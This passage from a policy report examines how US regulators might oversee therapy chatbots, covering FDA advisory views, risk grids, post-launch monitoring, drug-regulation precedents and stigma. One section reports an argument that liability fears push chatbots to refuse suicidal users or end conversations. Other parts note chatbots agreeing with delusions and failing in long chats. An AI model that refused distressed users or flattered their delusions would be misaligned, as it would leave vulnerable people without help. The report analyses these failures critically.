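Their conditions add a good deal of clinical work to prescribing. Before prescribing, the provider should examine the patient thoroughly, including for drug use or metabolic problems that could explain the symptoms. Patient and provider should agree in advance what to do if things get worse. The committee also discussed a one-tap button for summoning help, and wanted the prescriber to have information about how the patient was using the chatbot, whereas Rejoyn sends the prescriber no information.

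Members wanted trials that compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list and exclude as few people as possible. Besides symptom scores, the trials should measure how well people function in daily life and how often the software misses a safety problem. Testing should begin with clinicians overseeing the chatbot and proceed in steps.

The FDA then proposed selling the chatbot over the counter to people who already had a diagnosis. The committee was more comfortable with this for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression, and according to the minutes, members would consider it only for mild cases. They wanted evidence as strong as for supervised use, a reliable way to verify the diagnosis, controls to keep other people off the account, and long-term safety data. Requiring proof of diagnosis would be close to an additional condition for nonprescription use.

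Members also thought that trials might have to show that the chatbot does as well alone as with human involvement. A trial of reasonable size could do this, since ruling out a disadvantage of more than 0.2 standard deviations, or a little over one point on the PHQ-9, would take about 400 people in each group. The same trial would be far too small to establish safety, because even if none of 400 unsupervised users came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as one in 130.

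Diana Zuckerman had argued earlier that day that devices for major depression should not be available over the counter at all, given the pattern of suicide risk. The committee's distinction between mild and severe cases fits the trials of internet therapy, in which people with mild symptoms did nearly as well without a guide as with one. But a symptom score describes only one week, so someone would still have to notice if a mild score rose.

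The committee considered the next version, in which the chatbot would diagnose depression itself and treat people who had never seen a clinician about it, substantially riskier. A sound diagnosis means ruling out physical illness and other psychiatric conditions, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, and members did not believe that AI could reliably do these things. They were judging the systems of late 2025, so their conclusion needs retesting with current models. They also asked for close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, extensive randomised trials, and a mechanism that stops treatment or brings in help when the software is unsure, and these conditions should stay relevant for longer.

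The last over-the-counter version would diagnose and treat several conditions related to sadness. Members rated this version the riskiest and wanted a very high standard of evidence for it, including validated biological or behavioural markers of illness. They also feared that poorer patients would be given a bot instead of the human care that others received.

A multi-condition product may not always be more dangerous than one for depression alone. The committee was right that errors multiply with the number of conditions, but people who use a depression product can have other conditions too. A chatbot designed only for major depression may treat a woman with bipolar disorder for the wrong illness, while one with a wider range might ask her about past mania.

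Finally, the FDA asked about patients aged 21 or younger. Committee members accepted that young people badly need better access to care, and that a chatbot might help a teenager whose parents resist treatment. But even for a prescribed product, they wanted large trials run by specialists, versions designed for each age group, limits on screen time and continuous oversight by a clinician. Prescribers might also need special training, which would make this close to a restricted programme. The committee was very uncomfortable with any over-the-counter or autonomous use by minors.

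Some of this advice conflicts. The committee wanted to educate families about the device, but it also hoped to help the teenager with resistant parents. A rule for minors would have to specify when a clinician can approve use without a parent, which was not settled at the meeting.

### Scoring risk on two axes

Committee members had suggested borrowing from the way engineers grade self-driving cars, by how much the cars do without a driver. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, takes a similar approach to all generative AI in medicine. On the paper's web page, the agency says it is not proposing a change of policy, and it leaves open whether it has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

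The paper would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the software acts, and the other is how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the four positions on the first axis:

| Position | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | A score for the risk of future heart trouble |
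| Directs the user to act | Strong advice to go to an emergency department |
| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Drafts a prescription that a doctor must approve |
| Acts alone | Prescribes an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat |

The third example is this report's own, and the others follow the law firm's account. Software that acts with little independence can still rank as high risk if a mistake could be grave. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the FDA places advice on adjusting insulin high on the grid for this reason, even though the advice is only information. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm recommendation would not make it less directive. The agency may also rate software for patients as riskier than the same software for clinicians, since patients are less able to spot an error.

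A therapy chatbot is hard to place on this grid. The paper's examples of action include assigning a diagnosis and starting a drug order, and a chatbot that only talks does neither. It would seem to count as information, even though the talk is the treatment. Its place on the other axis depends on who is using it. Help with a business plan has limited consequences for most people but could ruin someone in a manic episode. A regulator could score the chatbot for the most vulnerable people likely to use it, or score it separately for each group and require more oversight for some than for others.

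The FDA recognises that a conversation can start as information and become directive, and it intends to judge whole conversations. It would also count errors in both directions, such as sending every sad user to an emergency department or reassuring one who needed to go.

According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA's paper leaves open which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, and how the grid relates to existing device classes. The law firm thinks formal policy could be months or years away.

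### An exam, followed by supervised practice

The FDA is considering tests, modelled on how doctors qualify, to decide whether a device is ready for sale. Patricia Areán, a psychologist at the University of Washington, had made a similar suggestion to the committee in 2025.

The exam would consist of benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test cases. They could cover ten abilities, including recognising an emergency, staying within the device's purpose, admitting uncertainty, and performing equally well for different groups of people. For a therapy chatbot, the most useful benchmark may be whether it stays within bounds under emotional manipulation and in long conversations. For the clinical confirmation that follows, the company could run the software on past patients' messages, let it work silently alongside real care, have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge real cases, or run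 a trial. The FDA would match the method to the risk and would not always require a trial.

The company would have to test the finished product rather than the underlying model. This makes sense because a developer's instructions and safety filters can change how the same model responds to a suicidal user.

Passing an exam is a weaker guarantee for a chatbot than for a doctor. A doctor who can recognise psychosis will usually still recognise it days later, or after an hour's conversation. DelusionEval found that models more often failed to discourage self-harm when they had a long history with the user, so a chatbot could pass a benchmark made of short exchanges and still fail after months of use. Benchmarks also can't show that anybody gets better, so a therapy chatbot needs a clinical trial however well it scores.

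### Less proof before sale, more checking after

The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a product before it goes on sale if the maker monitors it more closely afterwards.

Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, strongly favours replacing studies before launch with monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version of the software and can bankrupt a company before it has sold anything. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can reveal failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics has an interest in this view because its clients would save money, but the argument is persuasive for software that changes every few months.

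Michael Abrams of Public Citizen argued the opposite at the 2025 meeting. He said that the FDA too often approves first and looks for problems later, and that makers should show before approval how they will handle changes in the software's behaviour. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could keep up. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, adds that FDA guidance has long allowed for such an exchange, but the agency has been reluctant to make it. The agency may also need new legal powers for some of the monitoring.

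The FDA could reasonably accept uncertainty about rare harms at launch and rely on monitoring to detect them, but it should be much slower to accept uncertainty about whether a chatbot works. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 1,000. A trial with 400 people in each group would probably miss this, while a launch to 100,000 people would produce about 100 cases. Monitoring is therefore much better than a trial at detecting such harm, provided that someone records the cases. Trials are better for measuring benefit because they show how people fare without the chatbot. People on the Therabot trial's waiting list also improved, and a company that monitored such people as users would see an improvement that its product had not caused.

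### What doctors and business asked for

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Two of the largest lobbies, representing doctors and business, agree that oversight should depend on risk. The American Medical Association (AMA) called for "risk-based oversight" that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, and the business lobby wants requirements to rise in proportion to risk.

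The American Medical Association (AMA) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce differ over how far to trust software without a doctor. The AMA's general position is that physicians should direct the use of AI in health care. The Chamber's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urges the FDA not to presume that software is riskier because patients use it directly. It asks the agency to consider how an output leads to a clinical decision and whether a qualified person reviews the output first. It also calls for objective criteria with worked examples. It opposes sharp boundaries on the grid, on the grounds that companies would design products to fall just on the cheaper side. It prefers tests of particular tasks to any general finding that a chatbot is "competent".

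Both lobbies have interests to protect. Doctors gain work and authority if AI needs their approval, and the Chamber's members include device makers and developers of the underlying models. But the Chamber's own test supports fairly strict oversight of therapy chatbots. Its example of a low-risk tool is one that gathers information for a later visit to a clinician. Someone using a chatbot alone at night has no such visit planned, and nobody reviews the chatbot's reply before they act on it.

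The Chamber is right about sharp boundaries. If a PHQ-9 score of 9 allowed free use and 10 required a prescription, users would soon learn to understate their symptoms to stay below 10. Human review for people who score near the boundary would make the cutoff less abrupt.

Who should be responsible for these tools is a separate dispute. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that health care providers are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate their tools. That argument is fair for defects no clinician could see, but it is harder to reconcile with a demand that clinicians direct the AI, since people who insist on approving a treatment usually accept some responsibility for the approval.

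### Two pilots that relax different things

The FDA's TEMPO pilot already requires less proof before sale and more checking afterwards, with makers collecting data on patients while their devices are still unauthorised. Behavioural health is one of the pilot's four areas, and the FDA planned to accept up to about ten makers in each area. The pilot works alongside ACCESS, a Medicare payment model that ties part of a clinic's pay to its patients' results.

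Limbic and SonderMind can therefore gather experience with patients under safer conditions than in an open launch. But because every patient has a clinician, the pilot can't show how patients would do without one. It also has no untreated group, so it can't separate the software's effect from ordinary recovery. Clinics that earn more when scores improve also have some reason to choose patients who are likely to improve. The FDA could learn more from the pilot by asking a maker to randomly assign some patients to lighter supervision, such as a weekly check instead of real-time alerts.

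In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which AI from Nolla Health, a company, prescribes for acne without a doctor's visit. The software can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. Physicians review its decisions, closely at first and then less closely as more patients take part.

Utah had earlier let another company's AI renew existing prescriptions, which drew a rebuke from the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte. In *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, Henry quotes him as saying that trust in medicine "is not a feature" and that patients need "meaningful oversight". The acne pilot's staged review partly meets that objection, at least in the early stages.

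Therapy regulators could copy the stages. A clinician might approve each new user and read every conversation at first, then read them a day later, and then read only a sample. The timing would not carry over, because a therapy chatbot makes thousands of small decisions and the ones that matter most are rare. Acne, by contrast, is visible in a photograph, a prescription for it is a single decision that a doctor can check in a minute, and a patient whose skin gets sore can stop using the cream.

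In the Rejoyn trial, about one person in 25 reported clinically important suicidality over six weeks. At that rate, the first 500 users of a depression chatbot would include about 20 such cases. Even if the chatbot responded well to all 20, its true failure rate could still be as high as one in seven. To show with reasonable confidence that it fails in fewer than one case in 100, the company would need about 300 cases without a failure, which would mean following about 7,500 users for six weeks. A therapy pilot should therefore loosen its supervision after a set number of crises handled safely, however many patients that takes.

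Reviewing after the fact is also less acceptable in therapy. A doctor who notices a poor choice of acne cream can change it the next day. But people would have to be immediately available at every stage to respond to suicidal intent, and only the review of ordinary conversations could wait.

### What to monitor after launch

The discussion paper suggests three kinds of monitoring: repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians read a sample of real conversations, and watching for a gradual decline in performance. The committee also suggested tracking patterns of use and symptoms, and giving patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm. The table lists a plan for a therapy chatbot based on these suggestions. The last two columns are a proposal, since neither the FDA nor its advisers have set such triggers.

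| What to monitor | How | Reason to tighten | Reason to loosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed crises | Clinicians read conversations that the software did not flag | More misses than the agreed limit | Enough cases to show that misses are well below the limit |
| Worsening symptoms | Questionnaires at fixed dates, also sent to people who have stopped | More people get worse than in the supervised group of the trial | In a trial, unsupervised users do as well as supervised ones |
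| Heavy use | Hours, late nights, failed attempts to cut down | Use rises while time with other people falls | None |
| Use by excluded people | Interviews with a random sample of users | Many have a contraindication that the screen missed | Very few do |
| Deaths and hospital stays | Reports from users, families and clinicians | A cluster in one group or after one update | None, because many cases go unreported |

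A random sample of conversations alone would find few missed crises. At the rate OpenAI estimated for explicit suicidal planning or intent, clinicians who read a week's messages from 1,000 users might find one or two cases. They should mostly read conversations that the software nearly flagged, plus a smaller random sample to catch crises it misjudged completely.

People who stop using the chatbot are easy to overlook, but their outcomes may matter most. Some will have recovered, and others will have gone to hospital. A company that measures only active users will have no data on either group, and its average outcome will look better than it should.

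Speakers at the 2025 meeting disagreed about who should do the monitoring. Jacobson thought developers had to run the tests because models change so fast, with the FDA auditing the process. Leo Anthony Celi and a colleague from MIT wanted companies to open their systems to independent researchers, who could simulate crises. The two proposals are fairly compatible, since developers can test every night and outsiders can check whether those tests are too easy. The American Hospital Association has also asked the FDA to broaden its harm-reporting system to capture problems specific to AI, such as unstable behaviour, according to 24x7.

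More alerts won't always help. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association told the committee that people often ignore frequent alerts. A clinician who has 200 patients and gets 40 alerts a day will start to skim them, so the company should also track how long staff take to respond and how often they act on an alert.

### When the model changes

A company may change its chatbot deliberately, or the chatbot may change because the underlying model's developer updates the model. For changes a company can foresee, the FDA already allows a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes future modifications and how it will test them. If the FDA agrees to the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options under consideration,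 from keeping internal records of a change to getting authorisation before making it.

How much a therapy chatbot is retested after a change should depend on how the change could affect its conversations. A new colour scheme only needs to be recorded. New instructions to the model, or a new safety filter, should trigger the full set of safety benchmarks, because an instruction to be warmer could also make the chatbot more likely to agree with a user's delusion. A new underlying model should trigger the same benchmarks, including tests of very long conversations, and a return to closer human review for the first users who receive it.

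The benchmarks have to be large enough to show a difference that matters. Suppose the old version fails in 1% of simulated crises and the new one in 2%. Twice as many real people would get a bad response, but a test with 100 conversations would probably not detect the difference. The company would need about 2,300 simulated conversations with each version, which software can run overnight.

The company should then release the new version to a random share of users and compare them with those still on the old one. If more users of the new version get worse or need a person to step in, the company can return to the old one. This works only if the old model is still available, so the company's contract with the model's developer should guarantee advance notice of changes and continued access to the previous version. Without such a contract, the company can't promise a regulator that the chatbot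 it tested is the one patients are using. Nightly tests, which Innolitics has proposed since 2024, would at least reveal an unannounced change by the next morning.

### Moving between levels

Regulators should need less evidence to tighten oversight than to loosen it. If a depression chatbot misses twice as many cases after an update, the regulator can act within days to require human review of every new user, then lift the requirement if the increase turns out to be chance. Restrictions should also be no broader than the problem. Reports that the chatbot reinforces mania give the regulator reason to require a clinician for people with bipolar disorder, but little reason to take the chatbot away from everyone with mild depression. Each emergency restriction should have an end date, so that it doesn't outlast the model that prompted it.

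A company that wants the requirement loosened should have a trial comparing people with and without the clinician, and a good record since launch. The committee's advice suggests beginning with adults who have a confirmed diagnosis and mild symptoms. They could move from a prescription to an additional condition, with human review of flagged conversations, while everyone else kept the prescription. If that group did as well as before, people with moderate symptoms could follow.

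How often the clinicians change something is useful evidence too. But if they reviewed 5,000 conversations and changed nothing, the chatbot may no longer need them, or they may have stopped reading carefully. A regulator could find out which by having the company mix invented crises in with the real conversations and counting how many the clinicians catch.

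## Estimating the cost in access and stigma

Requiring clinical oversight would delay or turn away people whom a chatbot was helping, even if it identified every at-risk user. The size of this harm depends on how many people use chatbots for their mental health, what other help they could get, and how many would give up rather than see a clinician.

### How many people a rule would reach

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support or mental health advice vary widely, mainly because researchers ask different questions. In February 2026, one in ten American adults told the Pew Research Center (2026), a polling organisation, that they used chatbots for emotional support. Pew's report *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* gives the share as 20% among adults under 30 and 2% among those over 65. The health policy organisation KFF (2026) got a higher figure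 the following week, but it asked about any mental health information or advice, which includes looking up symptoms.

The best source on young people is a survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, reported in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026). It found that 19% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13% in a similar survey a year earlier. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) reports a lower figure from Pew.

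| People surveyed | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US adults, February 2026 | Using chatbots for emotional support | 10% |
| US adults, February to March 2026 | Using AI for mental health information or advice in the past year | 16% |
| US teenagers, published February 2026 | Using chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Americans aged 12 to 21, November 2025 | Ever asking a chatbot for mental health advice | 19% |
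| Paid online panel, US adults aged 18 to 49, October 2025 | Using AI for mental health support in a typical week | 35% |

The last figure comes from *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, in which Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026) warn that their panel doesn't represent the country. People who answer online surveys for money probably use chatbots more than most. Estimates also vary greatly with the sample. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 40% of first-year psychology students had used chatbots this way, while an early 2024 survey of American students found 5%. The figures of 37% for Britain and 28% for Australia in *Generative AI as a de facto mental health provider* need the same caution.

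The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so the two national surveys imply roughly 27 million to 43 million adult users. Giving 27 million people a single half-hour appointment each would occupy about 7,500 clinicians full-time for a year. Those clinicians would see fewer of their other patients, including people who have never used a chatbot.

### What other help they have

Many of these users have poor access to ordinary care. In KFF's poll, 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 14% of insured adults. The share was 21% among Black adults, 19% among Hispanic adults and 12% among white adults. These groups overlap, since younger and Hispanic adults are more likely to lack insurance.

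Among people who had used AI for any health question, 19% told KFF that a major reason was being unable to afford a provider, as did 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. Among users under 30, 38% said they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) describes a late 2025 survey in which 27% of recent users didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% couldn't afford one.

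Most people turn to chatbots for convenience rather than out of desperation. The most common major reason in KFF's poll was wanting a quick answer (65%), and 36% preferred to look things up privately. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 48% of upper-income Americans used chatbots for health in general, compared with 28% of lower-income Americans. A clinician requirement would inconvenience many people who could easily meet it and a smaller number who couldn't.

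That smaller number has few alternatives. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* reports that 55% of American adults with a mental illness get no professional services. McBain's team cites a figure of four in ten for teenagers with recent major depression. The gap is wider for some groups. In the federal government's 2021 household survey, 52% of white adults with a mental illness had received treatment in the past year, compared with 39% of Black, 36% of Hispanic and 25% of Asian adults.

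In August 2024 the federal agency that tracks health workforce shortages counted about 122 million people living in areas with too few mental health professionals. The shortage is worst in rural areas. Holly Andrilla and colleagues reported in 2018 that about 65% of counties outside metropolitan areas had no psychiatrist. Living near a psychiatrist doesn't guarantee an appointment. For a study published in 2023, Ching-Fang Sun and colleagues posed as patients and tried to book with 948 psychiatrists in five states. Fewer than one in five could see a new patient, and the median wait was 67 days for an in-person appointment and 43 days for a video appointment.

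McBain's team found no clear difference in chatbot use between metropolitan and other areas, though one might expect rural teenagers to use chatbots more. Only 133 respondents lived outside a metropolitan area, so the team could have missed a fairly large difference.

It matters whether chatbots replace clinicians or lead people to them. *Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (2025) found that students used generative AI alongside therapy, while adults in a national sample treated it as a substitute. Ueda's team surveyed 511 AI users who had ever seen a mental health professional. Since starting to use AI, 57% reported no change in how often they went, 28% went less often and 14% went more often. Among those currently in treatment, more people had increased their visits (26%) than reduced them (16%). The survey can't show that AI caused either change, since people also stop therapy because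 they have recovered or run out of money.

In KFF's poll, 42% of those who had used AI for their mental health later followed up with a professional. Those who did not amount to about 9% of all adults, or 25 million people. Some only wanted to know what a panic attack was and didn't need a clinician, but others badly needed one. Ueda and colleagues found that people with suicidal thoughts had more than twice the odds of being heavy users, after adjusting for other differences. A rule aimed at heavy use would therefore reach many people at risk, but it would also most reduce access for those who rely on chatbots most.

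### Loosening the rules on two medicines

Nobody has yet measured what a clinician requirement does to chatbot use, but governments have often changed how hard a medicine is to get.

Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that hasn't responded to other drugs. In rare cases, it causes a dangerous loss of white blood cells. Prescribers, pharmacies and patients all had to enrol in a national programme, and a pharmacy could not dispense the drug until someone had reported the patient's blood count. *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia* describes testimony that the resulting delays had led to worse symptoms, hospital stays and some suicide attempts. The FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 to end the programme. In February 2025 the agency stopped expecting people to take part, and in June it ended the programme. The FDA (2025) still recommends the blood tests but concluded that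 the drug's labelling could manage the risk without the programme.

*Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or a related disorder. New prescriptions averaged 9.9 per 10,000 patient-months before the REMS was discontinued and 15.0 afterward. The rate climbed gradually, reaching 26.5 by April 2026. The share of patients taking clozapine rose only from about 6% to 7%, although perhaps 20% to 30% of people with schizophrenia might benefit from it.

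This is weaker evidence than it looks that the registry had kept patients from a useful drug. The average number of new prescriptions per month fell from 154 to 140. The rate rose because the database contained about 40% fewer eligible patients in the later period, on the published figures. If the missing patients were mostly people who would never have received clozapine, some of the increase isn't real. The study also had no comparison group, and Preusch and colleagues say they can't tell whether ending the programme caused the rise.

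A registry for chatbot patients would be fairly similar to the clozapine registry, which only added paperwork for patients who already had a prescriber. An ordinary prescription rule could deter many more people, because a chatbot user may have no clinician at all.

Buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction, is a less encouraging precedent for expanding access through deregulation. Doctors once needed eight hours of training and a federal waiver to prescribe it. Congress abolished the waiver at the end of 2022. The Associated Press (2024) reported that a year later 53,600 clinicians were prescribing the drug, 27% more than before, but the number of patients had risen by only about 2%, to 845,000. The average number of patients per prescriber therefore fell from about 20 to 16. This Week in Addiction Medicine (2025) summarises a later study that also found more prescribers with fewer patients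 each.

*The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* (Hayes, Cash and colleagues, 2025) compared prescriptions in the year before and the year after the changes, and found that the monthly trend stayed the same. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* found much the same result after an earlier relaxation of the training rules, in 2021. Across 33 communities in four states, the number of qualified clinicians rose in most places, but the number of patients generally did not.

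Kao-Ping Chua, who led the national study, concluded in *Why Aren't Buprenorphine Prescriptions Taking Off?* that ending the waiver had lowered a barrier but wasn't enough to increase use. Other barriers remained, including money. *Trends in Access to Medications for Opioid Use Disorder* found that significantly fewer patients were filling buprenorphine prescriptions in 16 states eight months after states resumed removing people from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

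After twenty years of special rules for buprenorphine, most doctors may also have become used to leaving it to others, and a year is a short time to change that habit. Hayes and colleagues point to France, where, after the country deregulated the drug, treatment rose by more than 95% between 1995 and 1999 and overdose deaths fell by 79%.

The history of the buprenorphine waiver is most relevant to chatbots as evidence about the supply of clinicians. It suggests that even if legislators let nurses, psychologists and family doctors all approve chatbot use, many wouldn't take on that role, and a prescription rule could still limit access. It is less useful for predicting what would happen if legislators later dropped the rule, since people could download a chatbot again without waiting for doctors to change their habits.

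### Adding a warning or a prescription

In 2004 the FDA ordered that antidepressants carry a boxed warning, its strongest kind, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents. It had pooled 24 trials with more than 4,400 young patients. About 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo. None died by suicide. The agency later extended the warning to young adults.

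The antidepressant warnings didn't prohibit prescribing, but it fell. A 2014 study by Christine Lu and colleagues examined the records of 11 American health plans. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below its earlier trend among adolescents and 24% below it among young adults. It was also about 15% lower among older adults, whom the warnings didn't cover. Over the same period, poisonings with psychiatric drugs rose by 22% among adolescents and 34% among young adults. Deaths by suicide didn't change.

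Lu's team took the poisonings as a sign of more suicide attempts, and suggested that the warning had left young people untreated. Catherine Barber, Matthew Miller and Deborah Azrael replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of attempts, and that other national data showed no increase. In 2024 Stephen Soumerai and colleagues, including Lu, reviewed the better-designed studies and concluded that the warnings had done more harm than good. The fall in treatment is hard to dispute, but it is much less certain that it led to more suicide attempts. News coverage, the economy and drug availability were changing too, and every young person in the country was exposed to the warning, so there is no proper comparison group.

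The drop among older adults suggests that a chatbot warning about teenagers could put off a 50-year-old whom a chatbot would help. A warning could also deter people without leading to closer monitoring. The FDA had wanted doctors to watch young patients more closely, but Elaine Morrato and colleagues found in 2008 that doctors saw them no more often than before.

All three of these medicines already needed a prescription. In February 2018, Australia made low-dose codeine prescription-only after pharmacies had sold it without a prescription for decades, which is closer to what a chatbot rule would do. Rose Cairns and colleagues reported in 2020 that codeine overdoses and sales had fallen by about half. That is a success for a prescription rule, and people did not simply move to stronger codeine. But pharmacists could still sell them ibuprofen or paracetamol, which relieve many of the same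 pains, and the study didn't measure how much pain went untreated.

### Stigma in both directions

Under a rule that requires a diagnosis, people must accept a label before they can get help. In 2015 Sarah Clement and colleagues reviewed 144 studies with about 90,000 participants and found that stigma had a small to moderate effect in deterring people from seeking help. The most common stigma-related concern was that other people would find out. Young people, men, ethnic minorities and people in military or health jobs were among those stigma deterred most.

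For some people the worry is rational. American pilots can lose their medical certificate, and so their job, over a psychiatric condition. When William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 pilots for a study published in 2022, 56% said they had avoided health care for fear of losing their certificate. A pilot who can't sleep after a divorce can now talk to a chatbot without getting a diagnosis. Under a prescription rule he would have to choose between getting help and protecting his career, and the survey suggests that many pilots would go without help.

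Special rules can also stigmatise the treatment itself. Critics of the buprenorphine waiver argued that it made the drug seem uniquely dangerous, despite a good safety record, and shamed patients who took it.

Clinical oversight could also reduce the stigma that chatbot therapy already carries. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found in *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* that 36% of adults thought chatbots did more to hurt people who use them for depression, and only 17% thought they did more to help. Adults under 30, the heaviest users, were also more negative than positive. Asian adults leaned slightly the other way, so the effect of a doctor's approval might differ between communities. Of the young people in McBain's survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63% had told nobody. A doctor's recommendation might let some of them talk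 about it openly, and at least one clinician would know what advice they were getting.

A prescription could also lead insurers to pay, as they sometimes have for earlier software. But this would help only people with insurance, and the uninsured are twice as likely to use AI for their mental health. Nobody seems to have tested whether a prescription makes people more or less ashamed of using a chatbot, so the net effect on stigma is a guess, though there is better evidence for the deterrent effect.

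### What people will tell a machine

Part of a chatbot's value may be that no person is listening. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen, telling some that it was automated and others that a person was controlling it. Those who believed it was automated were less afraid of disclosing things and showed more sadness. The belief that nobody was watching made the difference, and clinical review of the transcripts would take that belief away.

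In a larger example from the army, a 2011 paper by Christopher Warner and colleagues compared soldiers' answers on the official post-deployment health screen with their answers on an anonymous survey. Rates of depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts were two to four times higher on the anonymous survey. Clinical screening for access to an AI could miss a similar share of the people it is most meant to find if it relies on users' answers. Soldiers also reported more interest in getting care when they were anonymous, so privacy may help people take the first step towards a clinician.

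Software has already helped people take that step in England. The NHS offers free talking therapy that people can request without seeing a doctor first, and Limbic, the company behind Unpacked, makes a chatbot that takes these requests. A 2024 study by Johanna Habicht and colleagues, several of whom worked for Limbic, compared 14 services that adopted the chatbot with 14 that didn't, covering about 129,000 patients. Referrals rose by 15% in the services with the chatbot and by 6% in the others. In the services with the chatbot, referrals rose by 29% among people from ethnic minorities and by 179% among non-binary people, though few non-binary people had been referred before.

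The services chose whether to adopt the tool, so those that did may already have been better at attracting patients. But the results suggest that requiring people to see a clinician would deter fewer of them if they could start the process by talking to software. The English patients were applying for free treatment, though. In an American county without a psychiatrist, making it easier to apply would mostly lengthen the waiting list.

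### When a company would rather not discuss it

A rule can also reduce access without turning anyone away, if companies respond by making their chatbots avoid the subject of suicide. In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Jess Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a law student there, argue that legal pressure will have this effect. A company can't prevent every suicide among its users, so if a court can hold it liable for any conversation that came before one, its lawyers will want the chatbot to recite a crisis line's number at the first sign of distress, or to end the conversation. Miers and Yeh expect some users to feel ashamed or rejected, stop disclosing their thoughts to the chatbot, and take them to places with less oversight.

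They also expect companies to invest less in detecting suicide risk, and warn that applying clinical rules to general chatbots would bring in mandatory reporting, which already keeps some people from seeking help. They suggest legislators consider a liability shield like the one that protects American websites from lawsuits over what their users post.

The part about disclosure is convincing because the soldiers answered very differently when they thought their names were attached. The part about displacement is plausible, but nobody has counted how many people leave a chatbot that refuses them or where they go. Miers and Yeh also cite a study of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 of whom said Replika had helped them avoid suicide. Those reports deserve to be taken seriously, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how many people Replika made worse.

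John Whyte of the American Medical Association takes nearly the opposite position in *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*. He wants Congress to require chatbots to recognise a crisis, refer the user immediately and offer a clear route to human care. He also wants the FDA to review any chatbot that diagnoses or treats. He doesn't address the objection that companies might comply by making their chatbots refuse to talk.

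The law can count it as a failure when a chatbot refuses to talk with a suicidal user. A regulator could test whether the chatbot continues the conversation, asks directly about suicide and helps the user reach someone, and could mark it down for giving a hotline number and ending the conversation. Companies whose chatbots passed could get some protection from lawsuits. Protecting every company would be hard to justify, because some products failed much more often than others in the audit by Liao and colleagues. The companies with the worst products would benefit most and have the least reason to improve.

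### A break-even calculation

The illustrative calculation below asks how much harm a clinician requirement would have to prevent to outweigh the reduced access and added stigma. Its inputs are assumptions, and its purpose is to show which of them affect the result.

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Share of users at risk | 1% |
| s | Share of at-risk users whom the requirement catches | 90% |
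| f | Share of safe users whom a screen wrongly flags | 5% |
| d | Share of safe users who give up when they have to see a clinician | 50% |
| h | Net harm avoided for each at-risk user caught | Unknown |
| b | Benefit lost by each safe user who gives up | Unknown |

The Australian codeine figures make 50% a reasonable guess for d, though sales aren't the same as people.

If every user must see a clinician, the requirement is worthwhile when

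r × s × h > (1 − r) × d × b

The left side is the harm avoided per user and the right side is the benefit lost. If only users whom a screen has flagged must see one, far fewer safe users face the requirement, and the condition becomes

r × s × h > (1 − r) × f × d × b

Among 100,000 users, 1,000 are at risk, and the requirement catches 900 of them. If it applies to everyone, 49,500 safe users give up, or 55 for each at-risk user caught. For the requirement to do more good than harm, the harm prevented per at-risk user caught (h) must then be more than 55 times the benefit lost per safe user who gives up (b). If it applies only to flagged users, 2,475 safe users give up, and h only has to be more than 2.75 times b.

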